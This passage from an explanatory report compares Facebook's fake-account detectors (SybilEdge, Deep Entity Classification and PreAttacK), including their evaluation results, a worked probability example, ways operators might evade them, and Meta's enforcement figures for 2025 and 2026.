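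Both trials used a snapshot of the network, so they measured how well each method ranked the fakes that existed on one day. They don't show how the people running the fakes would have responded to losing them.

### Whom a newcomer approaches and who accepts

Both trials also left out the newest accounts, because a detector that relies on friendships has trouble distinguishing a real newcomer with few friends from a fake. Facebook's researchers designed SybilEdge for these accounts. *Friend or Faux* explains that SybilEdge uses data on whom a newcomer sends friend requests to and who accepts them.

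Facebook has labels for most of its established users, so it can estimate how often fakes and real users send requests to each recipient, and how often the recipient accepts each kind. If a recipient accepts 80% of requests from real users but 10% of those from fakes, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the sender is real by 8. A refusal multiplies the odds that the sender is fake by 4.5, which is 90% divided by 20%. If a recipient accepts everybody, an acceptance doesn't change the odds. When a recipient has answered only a few requests, SybilEdge moves the two rates closer together so that each answer counts for less.

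The researchers trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests and applied it to accounts that joined Facebook the following week. For newcomers who had sent more than 15 requests, its AUC was 0.91. A version that ignored the choice of recipients and used only their answers had an AUC of 0.80. The share of a newcomer's requests that recipients refused was a poor signal by itself. Its AUC was generally below 0.7 because many fakes had few of their requests refused. Alvisi and colleagues' proposed check, which flags accounts whose requests are accepted less than half the time, would probably have missed many of these fakes.

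The researchers also compared SybilEdge with older detectors in a country with about a million users. SybilBelief was the best of these, with an AUC of at most 0.77, but it did no better than guessing for new users who had sent more than 45 friend requests. Fakes in this group were especially likely to have befriended many people who accept anyone, and SybilRank tended to rank them above real users with few friends. This is direct evidence from a live network that people running fake accounts can defeat trust-spreading methods simply by sending more requests.

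### Features of the surrounding accounts

Facebook has routinely used another detector, Deep Entity Classification (DEC). *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that DEC ran for more than two years and led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of abusive accounts. The total includes hijacked accounts and spammers as well as fakes.

DEC describes an account by features of the accounts and other entities linked to it, such as the average age of its friends' accounts, the number of groups those friends have joined, or the other accounts registered from the same internet address. It calculates more than 20,000 such features, typically from entities up to two links away, and uses at most 50 neighbours for each. It ignores the account's own features. In one experimental model that included them, whether a user had posted a web address became the dominant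 feature, and the model flagged almost everyone who had posted one. Spammers could also have evaded that model by writing the address on a photo.

Human labels are expensive, so Facebook trains DEC in two stages. A neural network first learns from more than 30 million accounts that user reports and simple rules marked as abusive, along with a larger number of presumably normal ones. It condenses each account's 20,000 features into a few dozen numbers. A second model takes those numbers as input and learns from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers labelled.

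Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that Facebook's earlier checks had missed. They set the threshold for 95% precision, meaning that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive. At that threshold, DEC found 50% of the abusive accounts, compared with 22% for a version with only the first stage. A model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

Half of the accounts in that test were abusive. If the researchers calculated precision on this mix, the same threshold on a network with 5% abusive accounts would flag about one normal account for every abusive one. Facebook must have used a stricter threshold in practice, because reviewers who checked samples of flagged accounts over a month found that at least 97% were abusive.

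Reviewers also labelled 20,000 random accounts a day during that month. From these labels, Xu and colleagues estimated 3.8% of accounts on Facebook were abusive. Adding the accounts DEC had caught raised the figure to 5.2%, so they credit DEC with a 27% reduction. Facebook had earlier put the reduction at 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019).

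The 27% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that every account DEC caught would otherwise have stayed active, but other defences would have caught some of them later. Operators may also have replaced the accounts they lost with new ones, which they would not have opened without DEC.

DEC works somewhat like a GNN that combines neighbours' features in fixed ways instead of learning how to combine them. Facebook was also experimenting with GNNs, which seemed more accurate but took much more compute to train.

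### PreAttacK's probability update

DEC has less data to use when an account has few friends and little activity. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) introduced PreAttacK, which needs only friend requests that nobody has answered yet. New fake accounts on Facebook that eventually befriended a real user sent a median of 16 requests before a real user accepted one. If users had accepted requests at the rate for strangers in the 2011 field experiment, the first acceptance would usually have come sooner.

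PreAttacK assumes that new fakes approach existing users in proportion to how often earlier fakes did, and that new real users follow earlier real users in the same way. It calculates the probability that a newcomer is fake in four steps:

1. It starts with π, the share of new accounts that are fake.
2. For each user v who received a request from the newcomer, it computes the share of known fakes' earlier requests that went to v: P(v | fake) = (α + requests from fakes to v) / (α·n + all requests from fakes). Here n is the number of existing users, and α is a small constant that prevents a probability of zero when no fake has ever approached v. It computes P(v | real) in the same way from known real users' requests.
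3. For each user who sent the newcomer a request, it makes the same comparison, using the requests that this user sent to known fakes and to known real accounts.
4. It multiplies all the probabilities for "fake" to get F and all those for "real" to get R. The probability that the newcomer is fake is πF / (πF + (1 − π)R).

For example, take a network where 5% of new accounts are fake and α is small enough to ignore. Known fakes have sent 1 million requests and received 400,000, while known real users have sent and received 20 million. A newcomer sends requests to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and receives one from Dan:

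| User | Requests from or to known fakes | Requests from or to known real users | Ratio of shares | Probability of fake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | received 40 | received 200 | 4 | 17% |
| Ben | received 30 | received 100 | 6 | 56% |
| Cleo | received 10 | received 400 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Dan | sent 6 | sent 100 | 3 | 65% |

Before the first request, the odds that the account is fake are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by each ratio gives 36 to 19, or a probability of about 65%. Ana has received five times as many requests from real users as from fakes, but a request to her is still evidence that the sender is fake, because real users send twenty times as many requests overall.

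An exact calculation would also have to count requests from other newcomers, whose labels nobody knows yet. PreAttacK avoids this by using the counts from before the newcomers joined. Breuer and colleagues derive limits on the resulting error. For more than 90% of the newcomers in their test, PreAttacK would underestimate a fake account's probability of being fake by at most 15% and overestimate a real user's by at most 10%. The proof doesn't assume strong homophily, but it only compares PreAttacK with the exact calculation under the same model. If operators choose their targets differently from how the model assumes, both can be wrong.

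The test used more than a million accounts that had joined Facebook in one week and passed the sign-up checks. PreAttacK's AUC was above 0.75 after an account had sent two friend requests. It reached about 0.9 after a total of 20 sent and received requests, while the median fake account needed 29 requests before a real user accepted one. When classifying accounts by the requests they sent, a version that used only how often fake and real users approach fake and real accounts did little better than guessing. For these new accounts, the particular people they approached gave far more evidence than whether those people were fake or real.

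A detector with an AUC of 0.9 is not accurate enough for automatic bans. It might, for instance, catch 70% of fakes while flagging 10% of real users. Among 1,000 newcomers, 50 of them fake, it would flag 35 fakes and 95 real people. A platform could still use its scores to decide whom to check first or whose requests to slow down.

### What it would take to fool these detectors

The operator of fake accounts cannot edit the profiles or past requests of the real people those accounts befriend. For example, Xu and colleagues note that the operator controls how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The operator could control the friends' features too by surrounding the account with other fakes. But if that group has links to real users, the detector also uses those users' features in its calculation, and if it has none, its isolation is suspicious.

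This argument is weaker for PreAttacK. An operator doesn't have to change anyone's history if it can choose targets whom real newcomers often approach. Breuer and colleagues reply that such people may be less willing to accept fakes, and that each request from a fake would count against later fakes that approach the same person. But a request counts against later fakes only if Facebook eventually identifies the account that sent it as fake. If Facebook labels that account real, its requests count in favor of later fakes that approach the same people.

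SybilEdge addresses the same risk by noting that its detector is harder to evade when it gives less weight to who receives an account's friend requests, because a fake then can't look real just by sending requests to the right people. Ignoring the choice of recipients altogether lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.80. PreAttacK relies entirely on who sends requests to whom, so it works sooner but depends on the evidence that SybilEdge considers easier to manipulate.

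Operators could also send requests only to people who have received hardly any and whose histories therefore contain little information. A variant called PreAttacK++ adds the general rates at which fakes and real users send requests to each kind of account. It caught more of these fakes and raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02.

Using other people's behaviour as evidence also puts real users at risk, because someone could try to get a user banned by sending them friend requests from many abusive accounts. DEC ignores refused and unanswered requests, so this could work only if the user accepted several. But some people accept that many, as happened with Renren's second-largest group of fakes. If DEC flags an account, Facebook lets its owner complete a challenge or ask for a human review.

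### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Because both the number and the share rose, operators probably created more accounts, though rounding may exaggerate the increase in the share.

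Meta found 99.9% of the accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before any user reported them, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026). This percentage covers only removed accounts, so it doesn't include fakes that nobody noticed. Totals also depend on what a company counts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-up attempts that Meta blocks every day, but its definition of a fake account includes a personal profile made for a pet.

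Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. These averages are not specific to fake accounts, so they can't confirm or contradict the 97% for DEC.

Outsiders have few ways to check the figures. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt the 4% estimate because they come across fake profiles themselves. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* points out that Meta no longer publishes Facebook's number of monthly users, which outsiders had compared with the number of bans. Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate how common violating content is, so later changes in such estimates may partly reflect the new method.

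Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on the platform. This shows that determined operators come back after a ban. However, the report, Meta's totals and X's 2026 announcements of removals do not measure how much any one detector contributed.

### Labels, comparisons and adaptation

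Facebook tested SybilEdge and PreAttacK against labels that its own classifiers assigned later, when they had more data about each account. A high AUC therefore shows that early predictions agree with later ones. If a fake account evades all of Facebook's classifiers, the test counts it as real, and a detector that correctly flags it scores lower. The early and late methods may also agree partly because they use related evidence, such as friend requests. The tests of DEC are more convincing because they used human labels, though reviewers can also be wrong.

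Results also depend heavily on the choice of test accounts. DEC's AUC was 0.90 on accounts that earlier checks had missed, but 0.98 on a random sample of all accounts, including those that other systems had already caught. Some errors are also open to interpretation, because many of the real users SybilEdge flagged had sent large numbers of unwanted requests. Its designers argue that flagging these users can be desirable. That may be right for a platform that wants to reduce spam, but not for one that bans every flagged account as fake.

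Xu and colleagues explain that a randomised experiment that applies a detector to some accounts and not to others can overstate the detector's effect. If the detector covers only a small group, operators lose few accounts and have little reason to change their methods. They adapt once the company applies it to everyone, and the detector becomes less effective. A fair comparison would have to cover whole networks or countries for long enough to include that response, and Facebook has not published one.

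Facebook sometimes uses a holdout group instead. It waits before acting on a random sample of flagged accounts, to see whether they do something abusive. This shows whether the flags were right but lets some abuse happen, so Facebook doesn't use it for every type of abuse. The holdout group also can't show how many fake accounts the detector missed or what operators did after losing accounts.

There is little published evidence on how operators adapt to these detectors. Xu and colleagues write that operators sometimes adapted to earlier systems within hours, but that Facebook had received no reports of this since launching DEC. DEC's precision and its share of the accounts caught also stayed stable for a month. This is encouraging, but the results would also be stable if operators had already finished adapting. Breuer and colleagues also observed no response to PreAttacK, but the performance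 they report is from a past week, when operators could not have been reacting to it.

Facebook's estimate of the share of fake accounts among its active users has hardly changed. It was about 5% of monthly users in 2019 and 4% to 5% of daily users in late 2025, so the comparison is rough. Better detectors may have prevented a large increase, or fake-account operators may have replaced the accounts they lost. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.
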